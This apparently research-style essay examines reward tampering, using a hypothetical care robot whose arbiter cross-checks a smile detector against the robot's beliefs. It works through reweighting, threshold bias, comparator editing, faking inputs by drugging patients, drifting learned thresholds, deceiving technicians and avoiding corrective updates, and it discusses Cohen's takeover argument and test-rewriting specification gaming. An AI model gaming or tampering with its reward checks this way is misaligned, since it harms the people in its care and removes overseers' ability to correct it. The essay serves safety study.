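# Can a capable agent tamper with the arbiter that checks its sensory cues against its learned concepts?

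## The two value signals and the arbiter that compares them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it a high score. If the score depends on a simple sensory cue, such as whether a person in view is smiling, the agent can earn it with a fake smile. Basing the score on the agent's own judgment of whether the person is well lets the agent earn it by changing that judgment. A designer might therefore compute both signals and add an arbiter that compares them and turns them into one number.

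An agent that understands this arrangement has a new target for tampering, the arbiter. Nobody appears to have published a design with this exact kind of arbiter, but all of its components, and many of the ways they can fail, are in the literature on reinforcement learning and the brain.

### Reward, value function and world model

The agents relevant here plan ahead, as Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Such an agent has a world model, its learned knowledge of itself and its surroundings, which it uses to predict, for example, that a dropped ball will bounce. From moment to moment, a reward function gives the agent a number called the reward. In a machine, the reward function is code that the programmer wrote, and in an animal it is a set of inborn circuits. The agent also has a value function, its learned estimate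 of the rewards still to come. It takes the actions that its models predict will lead to high reward.

Byrnes's agent cannot query the reward function about an imagined event. It learns the reward only by acting, so it uses the value function to evaluate plans, and the rewards it then receives correct the value function. Suppose the value function rates an event at 10 points, but the agent receives a reward of −5 when the event happens. The reward prediction error is the reward minus the prediction, or −15, and the learning algorithm uses it to lower the value function's estimate for similar events.

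In textbooks, the reward depends on the world, whatever the agent believes, while the prediction depends only on what the agent has learned. With an arbiter, the reward also depends on what the agent has learned, because one of the two signals that go into it is learned.

One reason to want this is that nobody has a good reward function. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code of a future AI that learns as the brain does. Programmers could put whatever they liked in the slot, but he says it is an open problem what would make the AI care whether people live or die.

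### How fakes get past a cue

The simplest candidate is a cue signal, a value score that a simple, fixed detector computes from sensory input. Animals have many such detectors. In *Two subsystems*, from his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes gives the example of a mouse that runs when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its field of view. The blob is often a bird, but the mouse's genome could not attach the running to the concept "bird", because the mouse learns its concepts after birth and the genome could not specify in advance which neurons will store each one. For the same reason, Byrnes argues, the brain needs two separate systems for processing sensory input, a learned one for understanding the world and an inborn one for triggering reactions. The inborn system works from the first day and does not depend on what the animal later comes to believe.

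The drawback is that sensory cues are crude. Goslings follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. In nature that is almost always their mother, but Byrnes notes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a later part of the series, that they will also follow boots and boxes.

Hibbard (2001) proposed a cue of this kind for AI in *Super-intelligent Machines*. Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and the result would be hard-wired as the innate values of more intelligent machines. The detector is learned, but the learning ends before the more intelligent machine starts, so the detector is fixed for that machine.

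In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as replying that "euphoride", evidently an imaginary happiness drug, would satisfy such a reward, as would vast numbers of tiny mannequins. In a later chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

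Hibbard has a point about the pictures, but a drugged patient's smile is a real smile on a human face, and a flawless face recognizer would score it as one. Better recognition would let fewer fakes through, but the detector would still measure smiles, whatever causes them.

The problem is not limited to smiles. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* discusses specification gaming, in which a reward function rewards behaviour contrary to what the programmer wanted. For example, an agent that earns points when its code passes a set of automatic tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Byrnes also worries more generally about any reward function that depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Such a function cannot punish lying without also, in effect, punishing getting caught, and he expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. This is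 one reason to let the reward function depend on what the agent is thinking.

### Why the reward needs concepts, and what reasoning does to them

A concept signal is a value score read from the agent's learned understanding of the situation, such as its belief that a person is well. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses a story about a spider to argue for having something like this signal.

Suppose a person either sees a big spider or has good reason to believe that one is nearby but out of sight. Both situations are dangerous. Evolution could build a detector for the visible spider, but it had no direct way to detect the hidden one, because believing that it is there depends on learned concepts. Now suppose the reward function punishes only the visible spider. At first the hidden spider seems bad too, because it calls up many of the same thoughts. But no punishment arrives while the spider is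 out of sight, so the learning algorithm gradually picks up on the difference. The person comes to feel fine about hidden spiders, and can then relieve the fear of a visible one by closing their eyes.

Byrnes's solution is to have some of the learning happen before the reward is computed. A predictor learns from the visible cases, generalizes to the hidden ones, and feeds its output into the reward function. The hidden spider then produces actual negative reward every time, so the aversion lasts. Similarly, a caregiving agent whose reward depended only on visible faces would learn not to care about a patient in the next room.

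But a reward that responds to beliefs can also be obtained by changing them. Byrnes says people can get a reward merely by thinking, as when someone puzzles over a remark for an hour, realizes it was a compliment, and feels good. The mechanism works just as well when the thought is false. He uses the name "Sympathy Reward" for the pleasure people take in their friends' seeming happy and the displeasure they take in their friends' seeming to suffer. The displeasure gives a person a motive to help, but also a motive to stop noticing the suffering. They can look away, think of the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, or as not quite a person, or come up with a false rationalization on which the sufferer is doing fine. Byrnes thinks all of these happen in practice. He is puzzled that people ever do pay attention to a suffering friend, and his partial explanations include the pleasure of imagining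 oneself as compassionate and the way anxiety draws attention back to a problem.

A machine would have neither of these unless someone built them in. Other people can also influence the signal from outside, since a good actor can gain sympathy by projecting feelings.

This picture is a theory, and Byrnes argues for this part of it mostly from everyday experience. Another researcher, writing in the magazine Asterisk, gives a friendly account of his work and finds support for the theory in neuroscience, but calls it "far from validated in its details". The worry about rationalization doesn't require the whole theory, only an agent whose reward rises with a belief and whose choices about what to look at and think about affect what it ends up believing.

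### The case for a cross-check

A fake smile changes the sensory input but not necessarily the agent's understanding, and an agent that staged the smile will usually know that it did. A rationalization changes the agent's understanding but not the patient's face. In either case, one of the two value signals rises while the other stays low, so a large gap between them is evidence that something is wrong.

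Comparing the two signals is like checking one instrument against another of a different make. It works only to the extent that the two don't fail together. If the agent's learned concepts rely heavily on faces, for example, a good enough fake could raise both signals at once.

Hibbard proposed both kinds of value signal in 2001. Besides the hard-wired recognizer, he suggested that machines learn to predict future human happiness, and measures such as health and wealth, and that these predictions also serve as emotional values. He did not propose checking one value against another.

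### Partially grounded reward

The closest published idea to the arbiter seems to be what Byrnes calls a partially grounded reward signal in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. This signal mixes information that comes directly from the world or the body with information the agent has learned.

His example is a person who has the idea of eating a salty cracker. A learned predictor, which he calls an assessment function, takes in the idea and outputs something like "this plan will result in eating salt", relying entirely on what the person has learned about crackers. Then, without relying on learned concepts, the brainstem registers directly from the body that salt is low and sends a positive reward for the thought. There may be dozens of assessment functions, each with its own fixed subject, and a comparatively simple formula turns their outputs into a judgement of the plan. The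 formula can change with circumstances, so a plan that leads to a large meal gains points when the person is hungry and loses them when the person is overfull.

Byrnes offers this as a possible compromise for AI. An agent that learns as people do would presumably need many reward signals every second, but real ground truth, such as a human's verdict on what the agent has just done, is likely to be rare and expensive. A purely learned reward is easy to supply that often, but it is only as good as the learned model behind it. He also likes that a short formula with a few dozen inputs is easier to read than a tangle of learned desires, and that a supervisor could change the agent's motives at once by changing the formula. But if a supervisor can edit the formula that easily, the agent may be able to tamper with it too.

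The cracker circuit combines its two inputs without checking one against the other. It could hardly check them, because one signals that the body is low on salt and the other that a plan leads to salt. The body's salt level is not evidence about whether the cracker is salty.

Byrnes's sketch of young children's fear of strangers, in the part of the series that discusses the goslings, comes closer to describing a comparison. Inborn heuristics based on sight, sound and smell signal that an adult is present, which triggers fear by default. The circuit that triggers the fear also receives the child's learned predictions. At the first meeting these are neutral, so the child is scared and learns to expect fear. If the stranger stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the fear fades and the predictions change. At the next meeting the child predicts safety and play, and the circuit's output follows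 that prediction even though the heuristics still signal an adult.

Here both inputs bear on the same question, whether this person is dangerous. When they differ, the circuit defers to the learned prediction once that prediction is reassuring, whereas a cross-check would treat the difference itself as a warning. Byrnes presents the sketch as practice in thinking about such circuits and does not insist that human children work this way.

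Birdsong is a better-studied case of reward from a comparison. According to Asterisk, a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times, while dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised version or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So at least one animal brain computes reward by comparing sensory input with something learned, and can turn the comparison down depending on the situation.

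### A care robot with an arbiter

Numbers make the arbiter easier to reason about. The robot in this example is an invention for the purpose, and so are its settings.

The robot looks after a patient at home. Its cue signal, c, comes from a fixed detector of smiles and cheerful voices. Its concept signal, k, is its own estimate that the patient is well. Both run from 0 to 1. The arbiter outputs a single value, V, by this rule:

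V = wc + (1 − w)k if the gap between c and k is at most t

V = 0 otherwise

The weight, w, is the cue signal's share of the output. The arbiter withholds reward when the two signals differ by more than the disagreement threshold, t. Let w = 0.5 and t = 0.3.

| Situation | c | k | Gap | Plain average | Arbiter's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest care | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Faked smile | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
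| Rationalized belief | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the threshold, a robot gets nothing for drugging the patient into smiling or for persuading itself that a miserable patient is fine. A plain average would give it 0.6 for either, nearly as much as it gets for honest care and probably for much less work.

The rule can give the wrong score even when nobody interferes with it. If a patient who rarely smiles is doing well, with c = 0.4 and k = 0.8, the gap is 0.4 and the robot gets nothing for good care. The threshold also leaves some room for cheating. A robot that honestly puts the patient's condition at 0.7 can push the smile up to 1, which makes a gap of exactly 0.3, and get 0.85 instead of 0.7. A robot that falsifies both signals, so that c = k = 1, gets the full score of 1. A designer could lower the threshold to limit the gain from faking the smile alone, but then more robots would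 get nothing for good care.

This all assumes that the weight w, the threshold t and the rule stay as the designer left them. They are two numbers and a few lines of code inside the robot, and a robot that learns enough about itself may discover them. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise the score of the faked smile in the table from 0 to 0.6, even though neither the fake nor the patient's condition had improved. The robot could also tamper with the weight and the code, so the arbiter needs protection.

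## Three ways to influence the comparison

The care robot's arbiter consists of a weight, a disagreement threshold and a rule that applies them, and tampering with each has a different effect on the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward. It separates influence on the reward function from influence on the function's inputs. The arbiter is part of the care robot's reward function and takes the cue and concept signals as inputs. The paper doesn't include an arbiter, so dividing arbiter tampering into three kinds extends its scheme.

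### Reweighting, threshold bias and comparator editing

Reweighting is tampering that changes the weight, w. A higher w helps a robot that can fake smiles, and a lower w helps one that is good at deceiving itself.

Threshold bias is tampering that changes the disagreement threshold, t. Usually the robot raises t so that the arbiter accepts a gap it would have rejected. If a designer uses two thresholds, one for a patient who looks better than the robot believes and one for a patient who looks worse, the robot could raise only the one that interferes with its goal.

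Comparator editing is tampering that changes the rule so that no values of w and t between 0 and 1 would make the original rule give the same outputs. The original rule limits what a robot can gain by changing the settings, because its output is always either 0 or a number between c and k. Setting t to 1 switches the check off, since the gap can never exceed 1, but the robot still needs at least one high signal to get a high score. If the patient looks miserable and the robot knows it, with c = k = 0.2, no settings give more than 0.2. An edited rule could return 1 regardless of c and k.

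Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could potentially use the bug to set its own score. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write one itself. A care robot might reach its comparator by either route, without having to open a file and edit it.

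Overwriting the arbiter's output has the same effect as editing the rule, so it also counts as comparator editing. The closest animal parallel is an experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. The researchers installed those electrodes, whereas a robot that edits its comparator makes the change itself.

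### What a faked smile earns

Suppose the robot has drugged its patient into smiling. The cue signal is 1, and the concept signal is accurately 0.2. Genuine care would have earned the robot 0.7.

| Tampering | w | t | Output for the faked smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reweighting | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Threshold bias | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reweighting and threshold bias | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
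| Comparator editing: the rule always returns 1 | any | any | 1 |

Changing the weight alone gets the robot no reward, because the gap is still 0.8 and the arbiter still withholds the reward. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes the arbiter accept the fake, but half of the output still comes from the robot's own knowledge that the patient is doing badly, so the fake earns less reward than honest care. With the threshold at 0.8, the weight must exceed 0.625 before the fake earns more. A robot that tampers only with the settings therefore has to change both to gain from a fake this blatant.

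Smaller fakes are different. When the gap is within the threshold, the arbiter's rule is equivalent to

V = k + w(c − k)

The score is the robot's estimate of the patient's condition plus a bonus equal to the weight times the gap. The gap is at most t, so the bonus is at most wt, which is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 with the original settings. The robot gained this same amount earlier by pushing the smile up to 1 for a patient it honestly put at 0.7. Reweighting now raises the score on its own, since with w = 1 the same small fake gives a score of 1.

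The same reasoning applies to a robot that rationalizes instead of manipulating the patient's face. Its score can exceed the cue signal by at most (1 − w)t. Lowering the weight w to limit the gain from faked smiles therefore increases the possible gain from rationalizing. The two limits add up to t, so only a lower threshold reduces both.

The limit of 0.15 also has a loophole. It restricts how far the score can rise above the robot's honest estimate, but the robot may have been getting much less than that estimate. It was getting nothing for the patient who is doing well but rarely smiles, where c = 0.4 and k = 0.8. If it fakes a smile that brings c to 1, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the score jumps to 0.9. The robot should have been getting most of that score already, but the arbiter gives it only after the fake.

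### Faked inputs and slack in the threshold

All of these limits assume that the robot falsifies at most one of the two signals. A robot that falsifies both through input tampering gets the full score from an arbiter that works as designed. Locking the weight, the threshold and the code would not prevent this.

Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as an agent changing how the reward function's observations relate to the task-relevant features of the world, beyond the range its designers intended. Some variation in that relationship is normal, for example when an agent turns its head and its camera sees something else. In one of their examples of tampering, an agent that is rewarded for the diamonds it appears to have collected adds fake diamonds to its observations.

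The definition has to refer to features that matter for the task. A camera with a photograph in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture now reveals less about diamonds, or about a patient.

The robot that drugs a patient into smiling has therefore tampered with the input, even though the camera and detector work and the smile is real. The designers care about whether the patient is well, and the drug breaks the usual connection between smiling and being well.

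The concept signal has an extra weakness, because the arbiter has to read it out of something the robot has learned. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can store the same belief in different formats. One might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for one format would reward the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the other. Suppose the care robot's two possibilities are "well" and "unwell", in that order, and the arbiter takes the first number as k. A robot that is 90% sure its patient is unwell could reverse the format and send the arbiter a k of 0.9 without changing its own belief. Further training could also change the format without any tampering, and the arbiter would misread the belief in the same way.

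Gaming is easier to confuse with tampering. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post for general readers by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, distinguishes the two by what happens to the reward function. An agent games the function by exploiting a mistake in its specification, and tampers with it by actively changing it. In their example of tampering, words on a grid spell out what earns reward, and the agent can push those words around.

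Suppose the care robot tells a joke just before each reading. The patient laughs, c rises to 1, k stays at 0.7, and the robot gets 0.85. The robot has not changed any part of the arbiter, and because people ordinarily smile at jokes, the relationship between smiles and well-being is within its normal range. The robot is using slack that the designers left in the threshold. They could measure at random times or tighten t, but better protection for the arbiter wouldn't help.

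The line between gaming and input tampering is less clear. The 2021 paper excludes gaming from reward tampering in its introduction, but later describes input tampering as a specific kind of gaming. Suppose a robot makes people smile with jokes, then with nagging, then with a mild sedative. At some point it crosses from gaming to input tampering, and that point depends on how much variation the designers meant to allow. The exact point makes little difference to the arbiter's own security, because none of these methods changes the arbiter's settings or code.

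### When a changed setting is legitimate

Designers will sometimes need to change the arbiter, so a new value of w or t is not by itself a sign of tampering. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making a condition fail that its designers or users assumed, explicitly or implicitly, would hold. The designers and users hope that under these conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, immediately or eventually. Typical conditions are that the agent does not change the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function.

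The care robot's designers might settle on three conditions: only authorised technicians change the arbiter, the information those technicians rely on is true, and their corrections reach the robot.

The smile detector is useless for a patient with facial paralysis, so a technician might set w to 0 and t to 1, making the score depend entirely on the concept signal. This change is more drastic than any in the table, and it removes the cross-check altogether. It may be unwise, but it is a recalibration because all three conditions hold.

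If the technician acted on a true report from the robot, the change is still a recalibration. The robot has influenced its arbiter, but in a way the designers allowed for. If the robot invented the paralysis, it has tampered with the arbiter, even though the technician typed in the same two numbers.

An agent can also tamper by avoiding a change. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent carries rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes a user standing in the grid, the user corrects the mistake. Two other tiles let the agent change the reward function. The agent is meant neither to step on those tiles nor to walk around the user, so walking around the user breaks a condition even though it changes no settings. Similarly, if the factory shipped a care robot with t = 0.8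 by mistake, the robot would be tampering if it stayed out of range of the update server to avoid the correction.

The test does not depend on intent. A robot that accidentally overwrites its threshold while clearing its memory breaks the same condition as one that does it on purpose. Whether an agent would have a motive to overwrite the threshold is a separate question.

The test's main weakness is that someone has to supply the conditions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary mathematical model of an environment, with its states, actions and rewards, does not determine whether an agent is tampering. Someone must also specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what the agent must not do to it. Even a log of every past value of w and t would therefore not be enough to tell whether a robot had tampered.

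Tacit conditions are the hardest to apply. Suppose a robot persuades the patient's family to request a looser threshold by telling them things that are true but carefully selected. The designers got the true information they wanted, but if they never considered whether the robot may lobby for changes to its own arbiter, the test has no clear result.

### Arbiters that learn their own settings

Fixed settings work badly for some patients, so a designer may prefer an arbiter that adjusts w and t from experience. The robot can then change the settings through its ordinary behaviour, without access to the code.

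A common way to combine two noisy measurements is to trust the steadier one more. For the care robot, the rule would be

w = (variance of k) / (variance of c + variance of k)

Variance measures how widely a signal's readings scatter around their average. If both signals have a variance of 0.04, the rule gives w = 0.5. If the variance of k rises to 0.16 while the variance of c stays at 0.04, w becomes 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

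The robot could bring this about by making its own judgement erratic. A concept signal split evenly between readings of 0.3 and 0.7 has a variance of 0.04, and widening the split to 0.1 and 0.9 raises the variance to 0.16. The robot could do this by looking only at the patient's appetite one hour and only at the patient's sleep the next, and it could still be reporting honestly each time on the little evidence it had looked at.

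The robot could also make the cue steadier. A fake smile that never changes has a variance of 0. As long as k varies at all, the formula then gives w = 1, which puts full weight on a signal that contains no information about the patient. A designer could avoid this by measuring how far each signal is from a trusted verdict, such as a nurse's weekly assessment, but such verdicts are scarce, and the robot might be able to influence the nurse.

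The threshold can drift in a similar way. Suppose that at the end of each period the arbiter resets t to 1.2 times the largest gap it accepted, but never below 0.3. The margin is meant to prevent false alarms. Now suppose a robot has neglected its patient and honestly rates the patient's condition at 0.2. It can raise the faked smile a little at a time, keeping the gap exactly at the limit.

| Period | Threshold t | Cue signal c | Output with w = 0.5 |
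|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

After six resets, the threshold exceeds 0.8 and the full fake smile passes. The arbiter never withholds reward along the way. If the rule also counted rejected gaps, the robot could get there faster by faking the full smile immediately. It would lose one period's reward, and the threshold for the next period would be 0.96.

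At the original weight, even the last row scores lower than caring for the patient properly. But if the robot had also moved w to 0.8, it would score 0.84 for the full fake, compared with 0.7 for proper care.

This is arbiter tampering by the test of intended conditions, although the robot acts only through the inputs. Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for an agent's influence on how its reward function is trained, and they count it as tampering with the reward function. The distinction between inputs and settings is blurred in a learned arbiter, because its current inputs help determine its later settings. A fake that only raises the current score is input tampering, and one that also changes w or t is arbiter tampering as well.

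Writing the condition down is the harder problem, because every robot affects the data its arbiter learns from just by doing its job. If an honest robot looks after a patient who smiles a little less each week, the first rows of its log could show the same rising threshold. The designers could require that the robot never choose an action for its effect on the settings, but checking a robot's reasons is much harder than checking who has write access to a file.

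### Two human parallels

People also seem to require more evidence before accepting a conclusion they dislike. In one experiment in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, participants judged another student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. According to a description quoted by Decision Science News, those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for a reason to say something nice.

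In another experiment, participants tested their saliva with a strip that was supposed to reveal a medical condition by changing colour. The strip was plain paper and never changed. Participants for whom an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result.

This resembles threshold bias, with a looser standard for welcome results than for unwelcome ones. It can be rational. Someone who has always been healthy has some reason to double-check a test result that suggests illness, just as a technician may have good reason to adjust a threshold. The participants were also deciding how much evidence to collect, whereas the care robot's threshold limits how far two signals may differ.

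The brain also appears to have something like a learned weight. In *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) looked for the mechanism that divides control of behaviour between habit and deliberate planning. They scanned participants' brains during a game in which the participants moved through rooms to collect coins worth real money. Participants chose left or right twice in each round, and only the coins in the final room counted, according to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*. In some rounds only one colour of coin was worth money, which called for planning, and in others every colour was, which favoured habit. The researchers also varied the chances of getting from one room to another.

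The model that best matched the choices and brain scans, among those they compared, had an arbitrator that tracks how far each system's predictions miss and gives more control to the system that has been more reliable. The researchers located this arbitrator in two regions towards the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex. Its connection to a region involved in habit changed with the two systems' reliability, but they found no such effect for the regions involved in planning, so it may work mainly by adjusting how much control habit has. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) again reports reliability signals in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex. *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* (O'Doherty, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea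 to a brain with many expert systems that propose actions and receive control according to their reliability.

This mechanism would share a weakness with the variance rule. In the version that *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies to obsessive-compulsive disorder, the arbitrator estimates each system's uncertainty from its history of prediction errors. Anything that changes which errors occur, including a person's choice of familiar or unfamiliar situations, can therefore change the balance of control. O'Doherty hopes doctors may one day recalibrate the arbitrator from outside, by directly altering its activity to move patients away from habit.

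The brain's arbitrator decides which system controls an action. These accounts don't describe it as computing a reward, or withholding one when the two systems disagree. Neither this research nor the work on unwelcome evidence shows deliberate tampering. Ditto and Lopez's participants wanted a particular answer, but that doesn't mean they set out to change their own standard of proof. The coin collectors were just trying to win money.

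## Why an agent might want to tamper, and why it might not

A robot that can change its arbiter still needs a reason to do so. The obvious reason is to get a higher score. But a robot that doesn't care about its score might want to stop the arbiter from retraining it, so that it keeps its current desires. These two motives require different changes to the arbiter, and they can conflict.

### The argument from more reward

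The argument that a robot would tamper to get more reward has four premises:

1. The robot plans. It predicts the results of several courses of action and takes the one it rates highest.
2. Its model of the world includes its own value signal and the arbiter that produces it, which makes it a reflective agent.
3. It rates plans by the arbiter's future output, whatever rule the arbiter follows by then.
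4. It can change the arbiter.

If all four are true, tampering becomes an instrumental goal, meaning the robot pursues it as a means to something else it is optimizing. The robot can have this goal without disliking its patient, as long as it expects the extra output to outweigh the downsides of tampering.

Suppose the robot expects 1,000 more readings. Proper care earns 0.7 per reading, or 700 in total. Editing the comparator to return 1 takes 30 readings, during which the robot gets no reward, and then earns 970 if nobody notices. If technicians catch the edit at once and switch the robot off with probability p, the expected total is 970(1 − p), which is more than 700 as long as p is below about 28%. With only 100 readings to go, the edit earns at most 70, the same as care, so any chance of being caught makes it the worse choice.

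The robot also has a stronger motive to tamper when honest care can achieve little. A faked smile with a looser threshold scores lower than proper care of a patient who can recover, but some patients will not get better whatever the robot does. If honest care of a dying patient leaves both signals at 0.2, the same tampering triples the score to 0.6.

A more capable robot is more likely to have the abilities described in premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 3 is about the robot's goals, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would make it true. Designers can try to make it false by having the robot use the current arbiter to score imagined futures.

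### Telling the reward from what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason why such an agent might tamper. People might send an agent a large reward to tell it that something in the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong. An agent that acts on this conclusion has an incentive to take control of how its reward reaches it.

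In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, correctly stating how good the world is. A camera films the number, a program reads the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Two theories fit everything the agent has seen so far. Its reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the theory about the box is wrong. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

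The box is right by assumption, so better measurement wouldn't help. Cohen is wary of the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful designer could have specified the reward correctly. Here the designer did specify it correctly, and the problem arises because the reward has to be delivered through a physical device. An arbiter with a flawless smile detector and ideal settings would have the same problem.

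The care robot could think its reward depends on how well the patient is, on the cue and concept signals being high and within 0.3 of each other, or only on what the arbiter outputs. It can't tell the last two theories apart as long as nobody changes the arbiter. To test them, it could raise the arbiter's threshold to 0.31 and see whether a gap of 0.305 is rewarded.

The agent may not have to run the experiment itself, because technicians can run it. For the patient who is doing well but rarely smiles (c = 0.4, k = 0.8), the robot gets a reward of 0 on Monday. On Tuesday a technician raises the threshold to 0.5, and the robot gets 0.6 for the same care of the same patient. So even a legitimate recalibration is evidence that the reward depends on the arbiter.

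Cohen's argument needs six assumptions, which he goes through in Hear This Idea. A very capable agent forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. It does not start out regarding the intended theory as vastly more likely than the one about the camera. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will run an experiment when it expects to gain more from the answer than it loses by experimenting, and it loses little by experimenting. Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward, and a sufficiently advanced agent will beat the people who try to stop it. Cohen includes the last two assumptions because he expects the agent to defend its camera against every possible threat, which in his view means taking over the world. Tampering with an arbiter takes much less, perhaps only an unguarded setting.

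Whether the assumption about which theories the agent finds likely holds depends heavily on the agent's job. Cohen thinks it fails for a program that plays chess. The theory that reward comes from winning is far simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and the program could hardly test the difference through its moves. A care robot, by contrast, may already have to understand cameras, computers and technicians, so including the arbiter in a theory adds little complexity.

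An interviewer suggested blocking the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could then believe its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button that cancels it. For the care robot, the equivalent belief would be that its reward is whatever the arbiter outputs unless a technician cancels it. Enough such exceptions might make the unwanted theory too complicated for the agent to consider. Cohen would like people to investigate whether that could work.

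An agent's incentive to tamper also depends on how far ahead it looks. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent optimizing only the next hour's reward would take over the world, though he warns that it might break the clock that ends the hour. Similarly, a care robot that counts only its next 100 readings has no reason to use 30 of them to edit its comparator.

An agent can learn that reward follows the arbiter's output without wanting that output. A doctor knows that a thermometer left in a cup of tea will give a high reading, but she wants to know about the patient's fever, so she doesn't put it there. The agent in Cohen's argument chooses its actions to maximize reward, so it has no such reason not to tamper. Whether training produces such an agent is a separate question.

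### Does training produce a wish for reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that training an agent with reward generally doesn't make it want reward, or in his slogan, that "reward is not the optimization target". He says a learning algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever thoughts and habits led up to it. If the care robot was thinking about the patient's pillows when the reward arrived, the algorithm makes it more likely to think about pillows. Nothing in this process has to make the robot care about the reward itself. An interviewer on the podcast Hear This Idea gave Cohen a related example, in which a breeder picks the dog that is best at a task from each litter of ten. The dogs become good at the task without learning that someone is selecting them.

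Turner made the claim about model-free learning, in which the algorithm strengthens rewarded actions without using a model of the world, but it has exceptions even there. A contributor to an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, describes a neural network that chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A network with no input or memory that learns to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after the trainers swap the rewards. But if they swap the rewards often during training and feed the network a record of its past rewards, the trained network will switch levers after a few failures, perhaps five, without further training. A model-free algorithm can therefore produce a network that adjusts its choices to get reward.

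An arbiter whose settings change often could have the same effect on a care robot. If the score depends mostly on smiles one week and mostly on the robot's own judgement the next, a robot that works out what the arbiter rewards each week will score higher than one that simply looks after people, without tampering with anything. In the lever example, neither lever changed how rewards were given, so the example is no evidence that the network would take control of the source of its reward if it could.

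### What a simple updater teaches a planner

The care robot plans with a model of the world, so Turner's claim doesn't directly cover it. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about planners in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He pictures the value function as an agent's desires. The learning algorithm that corrects it is an updater, which he calls a demon. Only the agent understands the world. The updater has no information about what determines the reward or what any of the desires mean, so it uses rules of thumb. For example, after a prediction error it might adjust the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time.

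In this account, the robot comes to want the arbiter's output only if the updater assigns credit to the idea of that output. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wish for reward, where the agent wants more of it all else being equal, from a strong one, where it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak wish, and that the kind of updater he describes would probably produce the same result in a machine.

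One reason is that if credit goes mainly to things that happen slightly before an unexpected reward, the robot's helpful act comes at the right time to receive it, while the reward signal comes too late. Another is that the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit. Suppose a child learns that eating candy is good, and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. The child already expects the reward from the candy, so the updater has no error to correct and the idea of the brain signals doesn't become more appealing.

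A toy calculation shows how much the order of learning can matter. In it, each of the robot's desires is a number, and the robot predicts its reward by adding up its desires for the things it is thinking about. After every shift, the updater subtracts this prediction from the reward and adds half of the difference to those desires, split equally. For its first ten shifts, the robot thinks only about caring for the patient and earns 0.7 each time. Its desire to care rises from 0 to 0.35, then to 0.525, and finally to within 0.001 of 0.7. The robot then reads its manual and starts thinking about the arbiter's output as well. Its prediction is already almost exactly right, so its desire for a high output stays at about 0.

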